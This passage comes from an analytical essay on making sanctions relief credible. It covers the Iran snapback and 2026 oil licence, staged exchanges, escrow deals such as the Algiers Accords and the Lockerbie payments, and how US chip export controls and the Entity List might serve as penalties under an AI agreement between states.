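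Russia and China refused to treat the sanctions as back in force, and a voting rule that stops a state from blocking sanctions can't make that state enforce them. Because Chinese refiners were the main buyers of Iranian oil, the clause restored the sanctions' legal force more fully than their economic pressure. Reynolds and colleagues had warned in 2015 that sanctions work poorly unless the major powers coordinate them.

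UN relief lasted more than nine and a half years, about four times as long as American relief. A single government could start the process that ended UN relief, but it had to complain publicly, wait a month and accept that Iran would probably leave the deal. An American president could end the waivers without any of this.

### The 2026 memorandum and the oil licence

The next American relief for Iran lasted a much shorter time. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet from the Persian Gulf, to most shipping, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. A ceasefire began in April. According to NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement to end* (2026), President Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 June, and the prime minister of Pakistan, which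 had mediated, also signed it.

The memorandum allowed 60 days, extendable by agreement, to negotiate a final deal. In the meantime the United States would lift its blockade and issue waivers for Iranian oil exports and related banking, insurance and transport. Iran would use its "best efforts" to let commercial ships pass safely and would leave its nuclear programme as it was. A final deal would end all American and UN sanctions on an agreed schedule and include a reconstruction plan of at least $300 billion.

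The two governments differed on how firm the oil waivers were. Under the text printed in Axios' *READ* (2026), the Treasury would issue them "until the termination of sanctions". No clause set out how the United States could withdraw them or who would decide whether Iran had broken its commitments. The parties agreed only to set up a mechanism to monitor compliance.

American officials described a looser arrangement. One told reporters that the agreement gave the United States "a dial" to increase relief if Iran improved its behaviour, according to International Business Times' *US Releases 14-Point Memorandum of Understanding with Iran on Nuclear Issues*. Officials also insisted that they could revoke any benefit at any time, JNS's *US reimposes oil sanctions on Iran* reports.

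OFAC issued General License X, dated 21 June, and announced it the next day in *Issuance of Iran-related General License* (2026). The licence permitted the production, delivery and sale of Iranian oil and petrochemicals until 21 August. Hindustan Times' *US grants 60-day waiver on Iranian oil sanctions as part of* (2026) quotes its central paragraph, which covered even ships under sanctions. Buyers could pay in dollars and bring the oil into the United States where a sale required it.

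The two sides also disagreed about what Iran owed in return. Reuters' *US authorises Iranian oil sales as talks advance towards final peace* reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, linked the licence to free transit through the strait and to Iran letting in international nuclear inspectors. Iranian officials denied agreeing to let inspectors back, according to Bloomberg's *Iran Oil Waiver Offers Lifeline to Tehran as Talks Proceed*. The memorandum's paragraph on oil waivers does not mention inspectors. If the United States had revoked the licence over inspections, Iran could have said it had never accepted the condition.

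OFAC instead revoked the licence over attacks on shipping on 7 July, sixteen days after the licence's date. Gokmen (2026) reports for Anadolu Agency that Iranian missiles hit three commercial ships near the strait in early July, causing serious damage but no casualties; JNS reports two. An American official told CNBC that the memorandum was "entirely performance-based" and that "Iran will only reap benefits if they exhibit good behavior."

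The replacement, OFAC's *General License X1* (2026), banned new purchases and loading from the same day and gave companies until 17 July to finish existing business. It also required them to put any payment to a sanctioned person into a blocked account in the United States. An Iranian seller still waiting for its money on 7 July could therefore lose access to payment for oil it had already delivered.

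According to National Law Review's *OFAC Revokes Iran General License X* (2026), companies that had spent two weeks studying or entering the Iranian market then had ten days to check their cargoes, contracts, insurance and payments against the new terms. Foreign companies also faced renewed secondary sanctions, as Mondaq's *OFAC Revokes Prior Authorization For Iranian Oil Transactions* (2026) notes. The law firm Bracewell had advised caution when OFAC issued the licence, and the revocation made that advice look sound.

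Iran's foreign ministry condemned the revocation and warned that Iran would take any action needed to protect its interests and security, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Iran Condemns US for Revoking Its License for Oil Sale* (2026). In June, Iranian officials had also indicated that they would keep using their leverage over the strait if Israel continued its war in Lebanon against Hezbollah, an armed group that Iran supports. The memorandum declared an end to fighting on all fronts, including Lebanon.

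By July Trump had declared the ceasefire "over", and American aircraft were striking Iran again. The Treasury soon imposed new sanctions, as The Jerusalem Post's *US authorizes Strait of Hormuz wind-down activities, imposes new Iran sanctions* reports, although the memorandum had ruled these out while talks continued.

### Whether the revocation weakened the American promise

The revocation differs from the 2018 withdrawal, which came while inspectors were still confirming Iran's compliance. Missile attacks on merchant ships are hard to reconcile with best efforts to let them pass safely. If the United States had left the licence in place, Iran might have concluded that it could attack ships and keep selling oil. Ending relief after a violation does not break an assurance, and other targets that see the events this way have little reason to trust American promises less.

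But the licence may have given Iran too little reason to hold back. By 7 July, Iran had 45 days of permitted sales left. It had already been selling oil to independent Chinese refiners at deep discounts before the licence, which added only a better price, more buyers and access to dollars. Bloomberg attributed the rise in Iran's exports that June to the end of the blockade, not to the licence. The final deal promised far more, but Iran would have had to trust the president who had withdrawn from the previous one.

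We can't tell how much this mattered to Iran's decision. Iran also wanted lasting control over the strait for its own sake. Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* notes that the strait was an open waterway before the war and that Iran now sought to profit from it. According to National Law Review, the Revolutionary Guards carried out the attacks. If they acted without the negotiators' approval, a longer licence might not have stopped them.

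The United States also probably could not have offered much more. Republicans were already attacking Trump for giving Iran money before the main questions were settled, and a president who had just paused a war would struggle to defend relief he could not take back. A short licence may have been the only form of relief available.

The revocation seems a fair response to the attacks, but it gives other targets little evidence about what would have happened if Iran had complied. Officials had claimed the right to end relief whenever they liked, and sixteen days is too short a record to show how they would have used that right. If the memorandum had named attacks on ships as grounds for revocation, the United States could have acted just as firmly in July, and Iran would have had more reason in June to believe that it could keep selling oil as long as it didn't attack ships.

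### What separates a sound clause from a weak one

A good re-imposition clause makes sanctions easy to restore after a violation and hard to restore without one, which raises v without raising h. Five features help, and neither Resolution 2231 nor the oil licence had all of them.

| Feature | Snapback under Resolution 2231 | General License X |
|---|---|---|
| Defined trigger | "Significant non-performance", in the complaining state's opinion | None; officials spoke of "good behavior" |
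| Independent finding | A non-binding opinion at most | None |
| Notice | 30 days in the Council, after the deal's own dispute process | None for new business; ten days to finish existing business |
| Proportionate return | All the earlier UN sanctions at once | All the oil permissions at once |
| Protection for existing contracts | No penalty for past business, but little cover for future work | Ten days to complete deliveries, with payments into blocked accounts |

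A trigger works best when both sides can check it, such as a limit on the weight of a uranium stockpile. If the sender worries that the target will find a harmful act that is not on the list of violations, it can allow sanctions to return quickly for listed violations and more slowly, with more review, for anything else.

The sender's complaint is easier to believe when a neutral body reviews it. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The dispute resolution mechanism that could lead to the snap back* (2020) calls the Iran deal's process "but a diplomatic channel". It contrasts this with the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal of 1981, whose neutral panels could issue binding decisions. A sender will not wait months for a ruling while missiles are hitting ships, but it could suspend relief at once for a fixed period and agree to restore it unless the reviewers confirmed the violation before that period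 ended.

Notice gives the target a chance to correct the problem before it loses anything. JNS suggests that the ten-day wind-down in July 2026 gave the two governments time to settle their dispute. But by then Iran could no longer sell new cargoes, so it would have been negotiating to regain relief rather than keep it. But a target may use a long notice period to hide material or sell as much as it can. A month of extra oil sales is usually tolerable, but a month may be too long if the target could finish a weapon in that time.

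Sanctions should also return in proportion to the violation. Restoring every UN sanction over Iran's slight excess of heavy water in the deal's first year, for instance, would have been absurd. Critics of snapback, whose case Sanction Law (2024) sets out and rejects, said that the United States would tolerate small violations because using the clause would kill the deal. The reply is that paragraph 36 of the deal let a state stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part", but this answers the critics only for each government's own sanctions. The Security Council's clause brought back all the old UN measures together, and Iran had said that it would treat even a partial return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying.

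Protection for existing contracts matters most for the long-term investments that Iran failed to attract after 2016. Under Resolution 2231, returning sanctions would not apply "with retroactive effect" to contracts signed earlier, which many readers took as permission to complete them. Reynolds and colleagues thought this reading quite wrong. In their view, the clause meant only that nobody could be punished for business that was legal at the time, and the White House had said that long-term contracts would not be exempt. The clause also applied only to contracts consistent with the earlier UN resolutions, so it gave little protection to work that the returning sanctions would forbid.

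More generous terms are possible. In 2010 the United States exempted the Rhum gas field in the North Sea, which BP owned jointly with Iran's national oil company, from new sanctions. Under a general exemption, though, a target planning to cheat could first sign as many long contracts as possible. The sender could limit this by protecting only contracts below a certain value, or those registered before any complaint.

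All these safeguards fail if the sender has an easier way to restore the penalty. In 2018 companies left Iran after the United States ended its sanctions waivers, even though UN sanctions remained lifted. A target should therefore ask for the same re-imposition procedure to cover every sanction that could drive its trading partners away.

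## Staged exchange, escrow and concessions that can be undone

Re-imposition clauses apply once relief has begun. Before that, one side has to move first and trust the other to follow. Splitting the bargain into parts reduces how much that side can lose.

### How small steps limit the loss

Suppose relief is worth 100 to the target and what it would concede is worth 60. If the target concedes everything first, it risks losing all 60. If the two governments split the exchange into five equal steps, the target gives up 12 at each step and then receives relief worth 20. The table shows the target's position after each concession, before the sender grants the relief due for that step.

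| Step | Conceded so far | Relief received so far | Target's balance if the sender stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | −12 |
| 2 | 24 | 20 | −4 |
| 3 | 36 | 40 | +4 |
| 4 | 48 | 60 | +12 |
| 5 | 60 | 80 | +20 |

The most the target can lose is 12, and from the third step it comes out ahead even if the sender cheats. This assumes that the target keeps the relief it has already received. It can keep cash, but the sender can reimpose a trade ban it lifted four steps earlier. Small steps therefore do more to reduce the fear that relief will never come than the fear that it will not last.

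The sender also has a reason to continue until the last exchange. Suppose each part of the concession is worth 15 to the sender and each part of the relief is a loss of 5. If the sender takes the first concession and gives no relief, it avoids losing 25 but misses later concessions worth 60, because the target stops too. After the fourth concession, it would avoid losing 10 but miss 15. After the fifth, it would avoid losing 5 and miss nothing, so it has a reason to cheat.

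A target that expects this will not take the fifth step, which makes the fourth step the last one. The same reasoning applies to the fourth step and to each one before it, until neither side has a reason to start. The sender can stop this unravelling if it has something else to lose by cheating, such as its reputation with other states. That loss has to be greater than 5, which is what the sender gains by withholding the last piece of relief. In a single exchange it would have to be greater than 25. Splitting the bargain leaves the problem of the last step in place, but makes the loss needed to solve it much smaller.

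Twenty steps would lower the threshold further. But each step takes time to carry out and check, and gives opponents in both countries another chance to stop the process.

Staged exchange fails when the concession can't be divided, as with handing over a murder suspect. Some concessions look divisible but aren't, because most of their value lies in the last part. A state with ten nuclear weapons might give up nine with fairly little loss and still deter an invasion with the tenth. Suppose the target loses 3 from each of the first four steps and 48 from the fifth. It would do best to take four steps, collect relief worth 80, and then stop. A sender that foresees this will hold back most of the relief until the end, which leaves the two sides with one large exchange again.

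Sanctions relief can also be hard to divide. A bank that fears American penalties will not open an account just because some sanctions have been lifted, but a sender can release money in whatever amounts it likes.

### The instalments of 2014

The United States and its partners paid Iran in instalments under the Joint Plan of Action, the interim deal of 24 November 2013 that preceded the full nuclear agreement. It ran for six months from 20 January 2014. Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent and to dispose of the stock it held in gas form, diluting half and converting the rest to oxide powder. In return it would get access to $4.2 billion of its own money in foreign banks, along with some smaller relief. OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions Relating to the Temporary Sanctions Relief* (2014) gives this schedule:

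| Date in 2014 | Amount | What the IAEA had to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | $550 million | No specific step |
| 1 March | $450 million | Iran had diluted half of the uranium it had to dilute |
| 7 March | $550 million | No specific step |
| 10 April | $550 million | No specific step |
| 15 April | $450 million | Iran had diluted all of it |
| 14 May | $550 million | No specific step |
| 17 June | $550 million | No specific step |
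| 20 July | $550 million | Iran had fulfilled all its commitments |

Every payment also depended on Iran keeping its commitments in general, so most instalments rewarded another few weeks of restraint. This suits a concession that consists largely of not doing something.

The American government also dealt with the banks directly. OFAC warned that a foreign bank would risk sanctions if it released an instalment without written notice from the United States that the payment was allowed. Banks therefore had written approval for each specific transfer, whereas in 2016 they had to judge for themselves which Iranian business was safe.

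Both sides largely did what they had promised. According to Reuters' *Iran Expects Next Payment Under Nuclear Deal, Confirming Compliance* (2014), Iran said by mid-April that it had received four payments totalling about $2.1 billion, which matches the schedule. The Arms Control Association records that the IAEA confirmed in April that Iran had finished diluting half of the stock, and in July that it had converted the other half. Iran had also received the eighth instalment, which India paid through the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, according to an Iranian news report carried by Iran Watch (2014) on 9 August.

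The last payment is less impressive than it looks, because the negotiators were still working on a much larger agreement and had just extended the interim deal by four months. If the United States had kept the $550 million, it would have lost cooperation worth far more. It had also risked little. The American government put the total relief at $6 to $7 billion, while about $100 billion of Iranian reserves stayed blocked or restricted, according to The Iran Primer's *White House* (2014). A later American summary, Iran Watch's *Summary of Understandings Related to the Implementation and Extension*, estimated that oil sanctions would cost Iran another $15 billion during the extension alone.

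The 2015 agreement dropped this staged method for its main exchange, in which Iran moved first. Sanctions on banking and oil would have been hard to lift an eighth at a time. After that exchange, Iran needed the relief to last.

### Escrow and the hostages of 1981

In escrow, a third party holds the benefit and releases it when a stated event occurs. The side that moves first can see that the benefit exists and that the other side can no longer keep it. Escrow can therefore work when the target has to make its concession all at once.

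The best-known diplomatic case is the deal that ended the hostage crisis between Iran and the United States. Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979, and the United States froze Iranian assets ten days later. In January 1981 Iran still held 52 Americans. Iran would have nothing left to bargain with if it released them first, while the United States risked getting nobody back if it released the assets first.

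Algeria acted as intermediary, and the two governments never signed a joint text. They each made commitments to Algeria, which set them out in the Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), known as the Algiers Accords. The exchange worked as follows:

1. The United States moved Iranian gold, securities and deposits worth $7.955 billion into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank.
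2. Once the money had arrived, Algeria's central bank notified both governments, and Iran had to let the hostages leave immediately.
3. The Algerian government certified that all 52 had left Iran safely.
4. Algeria's central bank then told the Bank of England to pay out the money.

Either government could cancel on 72 hours' notice until Algeria certified that the hostages had left Iran. If the United States cancelled, Iran could still receive the escrowed assets by getting the hostages out within those 72 hours. If Iran didn't, or if Iran cancelled, the assets would go back to the United States. A last-minute cancellation therefore could not leave one side with both the hostages and the assets and the other with neither.

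The transfer took place on 20 January 1981, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1986), and the hostages left the same day. Ronald Reagan replaced Jimmy Carter as president that day, but he did not have to approve the payment because the money had already left American hands and only Algeria's certificate was missing.

Escrow also protected American creditors, and Iran received only about $2.87 billion of the $7.955 billion. The Bank of England sent $3.667 billion to New York to repay loans from groups of banks that included American ones, and kept $1.418 billion for debts still in dispute. The United States was to transfer Iranian deposits at banks on its own territory within six months. Half of that money, up to $1 billion, would go into a second account to pay successful American claims against Iran, and Iran had to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million.

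The exchange was unusually easy because the hostages' flight out of Tehran was a single event that anybody could confirm, both governments trusted Algeria to certify it, and the main benefit was money, which the United States could put beyond its own reach. In the same document, the United States promised never again to intervene in Iran's internal affairs, but it had nothing it could deposit to guarantee that promise. A dispute over the promise could go to binding arbitration, but Iran would have had to win a case after the harm was done.

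Most sanctions relief is hard to place in escrow because it is largely a promise about future conduct. A sender can deposit frozen assets with a third party, but it can't do the same with a promise not to punish foreign banks for the next ten years. It could put up a large sum that it would forfeit if it reimposed sanctions without cause, but a legislature would probably resist paying money to an adversary, and the two sides would need somebody to judge whether the sender had cause.

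### The Lockerbie payments

In the Lockerbie settlement, Libya, the target, put its own money in escrow, and the senders' actions released it. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that in August 2003, when the UN sanctions were suspended but not lifted and the American ones were in force, Libya agreed to pay $2.7 billion into an account at the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland. The money, up to $10 million for each of the 270 people killed in the 1988 bombing, would go to the families in three parts.

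| Payment per family | Event that released it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | The UN lifted its sanctions | The Council did so on 12 September 2003, and Libya paid. |
| $4 million | The United States ended its sanctions | It ended most of them on 20 September 2004, and Libya paid. |
| $2 million | The United States took Libya off its terrorism list | It did so in June 2006, but Libya had withdrawn the money in 2005. |

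Under the original terms, the United States had eight months to lift its sanctions. If it didn't, each family would get only $5 million in total and Libya could take back $1.35 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Abstains as U.N. Lifts Libya Sanctions* (2003). Libya could therefore accept responsibility and pay compensation without losing the whole sum if the United States kept the sanctions. The arrangement also gave the American victims' families, who had the strongest grounds for opposing sanctions relief, a financial reason to support it, though some still opposed it.

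The United States missed the deadline. Libya could have taken its money back, but instead it extended the deadline twice, the second time to 22 September 2004. President Bush ended most of the sanctions two days before that date (Blanchard 2006, *Libya*, Congressional Research Service). The timing suggests that the deadline helped, but Libya had also announced in December 2003 that it would give up its chemical and nuclear weapons programmes, which mattered far more to the United States.

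The last payment went wrong because the account closed before the United States removed Libya from its terrorism list. The families' lawyers obtained a third extension, to 30 April 2005, but Libya withdrew the money. Good Morning America dates the withdrawal to February 2005, while a press report that Blanchard cites appeared in April. Libya's removal from the list in 2006 should have released the payment, but the money was no longer in the account.

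Libya had made its payment depend on the American government, which had never been a party to the settlement and so had promised Libya nothing under it. The lawyers had warned the families that the three events "cannot be guaranteed", according to Fox News' *Libya Sets Conditions for Paying Pan Am 103 Victims*, because they were outside the families' control. In June 2006 a State Department spokesman said the matter was between Libya and the lawyers, VOA reported, though he also urged Libya to extend the escrow.

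The families had to wait until 2008, when Libya had a new reason to pay. That January, Congress made it easier for victims of terrorism to tie up a foreign state's assets, and an American judge awarded $6 billion against Libya and several of its officials over the bombing of UTA flight 772. Under a settlement reached in August, a fund would receive $1.5 billion for American claims, including $536 million for the unpaid Lockerbie money, and Libya would regain its immunity from such lawsuits (Blanchard 2009, *Libya*). CBS News reported that Libya paid in three transfers that October.

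An escrow account should stay open longer than the slowest event it depends on is likely to take. If it has to close at some point, the parties should decide in advance who gets the money if the event is late. The drawback of a long escrow is that the money sits idle, possibly for years. The 1981 exchange avoided this problem because it took only about a day.

### Concessions the target can take back

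When the sender can't put the relief in escrow, the target may prefer a concession it can reverse. If the sender brings back sanctions, the target resumes what it was doing, as Iran did with enrichment after the American withdrawal.

The earlier formula for the value of relief left this option out. With a discount rate of 5 percent and a 25 percent yearly risk of reversal, it put relief at about 33, too little for a target that must permanently give up something worth 45. Now suppose the target can recover a share k of the concession when the sender reverses relief. The recovery lies in the future, so each unit of it is worth only h / (d + h) today, which with these numbers is about 0.83. The target should accept if

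b / (d + h) > C × (1 − k × h / (d + h))

If the target can recover half of what it gave up, it loses about 26 in present terms by conceding, and it accepts. To accept, it needs to recover only a little under a third. Being able to take back the concession may also make the sender less likely to end the relief, because the sender knows that doing so would bring the old problem back.

A concession that can be undone is worth less to the sender, which wanted the programme to end but gets a pause that lasts only while both sides are satisfied. Even a sender that is confident of keeping its word takes a risk, because the target could resume the programme for reasons of its own, such as a new government or a new war, and would need less time to do so than if it had ended the programme. The sender will reasonably offer less for such a concession, or keep more sanctions in place.

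The best compromise is often a concession that the target can undo, but only slowly, visibly and with some loss. The oxide powder from the 2013 interim deal was close to this. Iran could have turned it back into gas, but some experts thought it would lose as much as 30 percent of the material, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Joint Plan of Action*. Iran would also have needed a special processing line, which it had promised not to build, and the IAEA confirmed that none existed. The senders would probably have had some warning, while Iran kept part of its insurance.

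The two sides' concessions are also rarely equally easy to undo. A president can restore sanctions in an afternoon, but a target may need years to rebuild a factory and can't recover released hostages or disclosed secrets at all.

### Technical guarantees

In November 2021 the European Leadership Network and the Bourse & Bazaar Foundation published a proposal in response to Iran's demand for a guarantee. *Using ‘technical guarantees’ to restore and sustain the Iran nuclear deal* (Batmanghelidj, Lawrence and colleagues, 2021) argues that written promises would not be enough. A statement by leaders had not stopped Trump from leaving the deal in 2018. Iran had sued the United States at the International Court of Justice under a 1955 treaty, but the court could not enforce a judgment, and the Trump administration had already rejected its preliminary order to exempt goods such as food and medicine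 from sanctions.

Their alternative was the technical guarantee, a project that would make abandoning the deal increasingly expensive for everybody. A good project would give both sides benefits that depend on further cooperation, and would require both to spend money they could not fully recover if they stopped. An airline that buys new aircraft, for example, needs parts, maintenance and training from the manufacturer for years afterwards, and the manufacturer and its workers have a reason to defend the arrangement. Batmanghelidj and colleagues also suggested a bank dedicated to trade with Iran, investment in the port of Chabahar, water technology and a regional centre for nuclear fuel.

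They point to the redesign of Iran's Arak reactor as a precedent. Foreign governments and companies worked on it together, and the United States did not fully withdraw the waivers for civil nuclear cooperation until May 2020, two years after it left the deal. The delay suggests that foreign investment may have protected the project for a time. But the redesign also served American interests by making the reactor less useful for weapons, so the United States might have tolerated it even if nobody had invested anything.

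The aircraft sales are a better test of the idea, and the result is mixed. Boeing signed a contract worth billions of dollars in December 2016 and lobbied the Trump administration to protect it, but delivered no planes. The European manufacturers Airbus and ATR delivered 16 of the 120 planes Iran had ordered. The prospect of American exports on that scale did not stop the withdrawal. Batmanghelidj and colleagues could fairly reply that most of the planes were still only on order, because banks would not finance them, so neither side had invested much in the deal.

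A harder problem is that companies want a guarantee before they invest, but the projects provide one only after they have invested. Under the proposal, governments would arrange the finance, perhaps with help from Russian and Chinese banks. But the United States was the party most likely to leave, and Batmanghelidj and colleagues accept that its own sanctions and politics ruled out large American investments in Iran. They suggest that it instead fund projects in neighbouring countries that would also benefit Iran. Europe and China would still have had the most to lose from an American withdrawal, which they couldn't prevent.

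### A grace period before withdrawal

A waiting period would have slowed the American exit from the Iran nuclear deal. *A Withdrawal 'Grace Period' Can Revive the Iran Nuclear Deal*, published in The National Interest before Raisi took office in 2021, suggests that a state wishing to leave should have to wait one or two years before it could legally reimpose sanctions. Sanctions could return at once if the deal's dispute body found by majority vote that Iran had seriously broken its commitments. The model was the World Health Organization, which the United States could leave only after a year's notice. A new Security Council resolution would make the waiting period binding.

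With the same numbers in the earlier formula, relief that always continued for a year after a decision to withdraw would be worth about 41 instead of 33. With two years' notice, it would be worth about 49, enough to justify giving up something worth 45. Companies would also have longer to wind down their business than they did in 2018. A bank might finance a ship's cargo, or even make a two-year loan, if it knew it could legally complete the deal.

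American officials objected that they could not legally bind a future president. They also did not want to need Security Council approval to restore sanctions. The article accepts the first point, that a president could ignore the grace period and quickly reimpose sanctions. It argues that breaking an explicit international obligation would at least have more serious consequences than leaving a political agreement. If Iran thought there was an even chance that a president would ignore a two-year grace period, relief would be worth about 41, and the same target would refuse.

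The objection applies to promises about what a later government will do, so it has less force against a bargain that both sides complete before that government takes office. Reagan could not have recovered the money Iran received on the day he took office, nor could Trump have recovered the instalments of 2014. For longer-lasting relief, the former White House official Gary Samore suggested insuring companies that do business with Iran against the return of sanctions. A company could enforce its insurance contract even if it couldn't enforce a president's promise. If sanctions returned, the company would get its money back, but Iran would still lose the trade.

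## Penalties for breaking an AI agreement and why a target would doubt their end

States that agreed to limit AI development would want a penalty for any member that broke the limits. The most likely penalties are ones that governments already use for other purposes. Training and running an advanced AI system takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies in a few countries can design them, manufacture them or build the machines that make them. A small group of governments could therefore cut off the supply of chips to most other states.

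| Penalty | Existing example | What the target gets back | How easily the sender can end the relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of advanced chips | US controls on sales to China | Chips that it keeps | Only by stopping future deliveries |
| Denial of chipmaking tools | US controls on equipment for advanced chip factories | Machines that still need foreign parts and servicing | Fairly easily, by stopping the servicing |
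| Denial of cloud computing, the remote use of chips in somebody else's data centre | A US rule of November 2026 | Computing time | At once |
| Trade blacklisting | The US Entity List | Permission for a named company to buy | By listing the company again |
| Financial sanctions | OFAC's lists, as used against Iran | Access to banks and payments | By listing the target again |

A sender can't recall chips it has delivered, so a target that fears a reversal would rather have chips than cloud access, while a sender that fears cheating would rather offer cloud access.

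As of late November 2026, no agreement between states limits AI development and backs the limits with penalties like these. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel was still not working in mid-November, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

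President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again that month and agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The best evidence on how such penalties might end therefore comes from controls that the United States imposed for its own reasons.

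### Chip controls on China, 2022 to 2026

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It wanted to keep China from getting processors that could support advanced AI and military uses, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026). Nvidia, the leading American designer of these chips, could still sell China a weaker model, the H20, until the US government stopped those sales too in April 2025. Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026) attributes this ban to the Biden administration, which had left office that January. The government cleared the H20 again around mid-2025, about six months before it cleared the much more capable H200, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

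The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025), the Commerce Department's export-control office, published a further restriction, the Affiliates Rule, on 30 September 2025. The rule extended the limits on blacklisted companies to any foreign company they own by half or more, to stop them from buying through subsidiaries. BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The law firm Dechert warns in *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) that the rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again.

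On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on 15 January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had previously presumed it would refuse such sales, but it would now judge each application on its merits. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and the buyer had to screen remote users.

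By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a congressional report described in Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). But Chinese companies held back on guidance from their government, and in May Nvidia had not yet delivered any H200s. It sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October, while about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter.

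The United States tightened its controls again on 16 November. The new rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The next day Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), the company gave no reason and already held approvals for further sales. Official permission did not keep the trade going, as with the banks that avoided Iran after 2016.

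### Conduct or trade bargain

None of these steps followed a change in how China developed or used AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists the suspension of the Affiliates Rule beside tariff cuts, as part of a deal in which China promised to buy soybeans, stop shipments of chemicals used to make fentanyl, and suspend its new export controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) describes a narrower exchange of the Affiliates Rule for the rare-earth controls. China had announced its latest rare-earth controls nine days after BIS published the rule. A government could conclude from this that retaliating brings relief faster than complying.

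The reasons for allowing H200 sales were mostly commercial. Trump said the sales would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Officials also seem to have hoped that Chinese companies would put less effort into making their own chips if they could buy American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. A Chinese company could improve its chances of a licence by screening its customers, but the Chinese government had no equivalent step to take on AI.

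None of this can fairly be called a broken assurance, because the United States never offered China chips in return for a change in China's AI policy, so China had no demand to meet. The controls take a capability away from China whatever it does, which puts them closer to Schelling's brute force than to coercion. They still matter to a future target, because enforcing an AI agreement would require American officials to tighten and loosen the same controls depending on whether a state had complied, and those officials have little practice doing that.

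### The Entity List

The Entity List names foreign companies and organisations that exporters may not supply with controlled American goods without a licence. For many of them, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that it will refuse one. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who is on the list. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee can add an entry by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove or change one. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a copy of the regulations checked in August 2026, contains the same rule.

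If all five departments vote independently and each has a 20 percent chance of opposing removal, a company that has complied stays on the list 67 percent of the time, as in the earlier example of five governments. If a majority could remove it, the figure would be about 6 percent.

A department that disagrees with the committee's decision can get around the unanimity rule by taking the matter to two higher committees, which don't have to be unanimous, and finally to the president. The company can ask for removal, but the export regulations give it no right of appeal if the committee refuses. A company with good evidence therefore needs every department to agree, or one department willing to take its case higher. A president who wants the company off the list for the sake of a trade deal can decide the matter himself.

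Removal can be quick when the departments do agree. The Bureau of Industry and Security removed Arrow China Electronics Trading a month after listing it, citing new information and promises of stricter compliance (*Revisions to the Entity List*, 2025). The removal seems to be relief for better conduct, but the trade truce may also have helped, since the removal took effect on 10 November 2025, the day the suspension of the Affiliates Rule began.

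### ZTE

The Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE has gone through almost every stage that a target of chip penalties would face. In March 2017 it settled a case over sales to Iran and North Korea, admitting 380 violations of American export rules and accepting large fines. BIS also imposed a seven-year denial order, which would have banned ZTE from receiving American exports, but suspended it on condition that ZTE kept to the settlement.

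A year later ZTE told BIS that it had made false statements about disciplining 39 employees involved in the violations. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Order Activating Denial Order* recounts ZTE's earlier claim that the discipline would send employees "a strong message" about compliance. ZTE had paid bonuses to many of those responsible, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018). BIS activated the ban on 15 April 2018. Without American components, ZTE had stopped its main operations by early May.

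On 13 May Trump wrote that he and Xi were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast", because "Too many jobs in China lost." Thompson Hine reports that he acted against the advice of law-enforcement and intelligence officials. He described the move as part of trade negotiations, according to South China Morning Post's *Two US lawmakers criticise watered-down Senate bill that allows ZTE to survive*.

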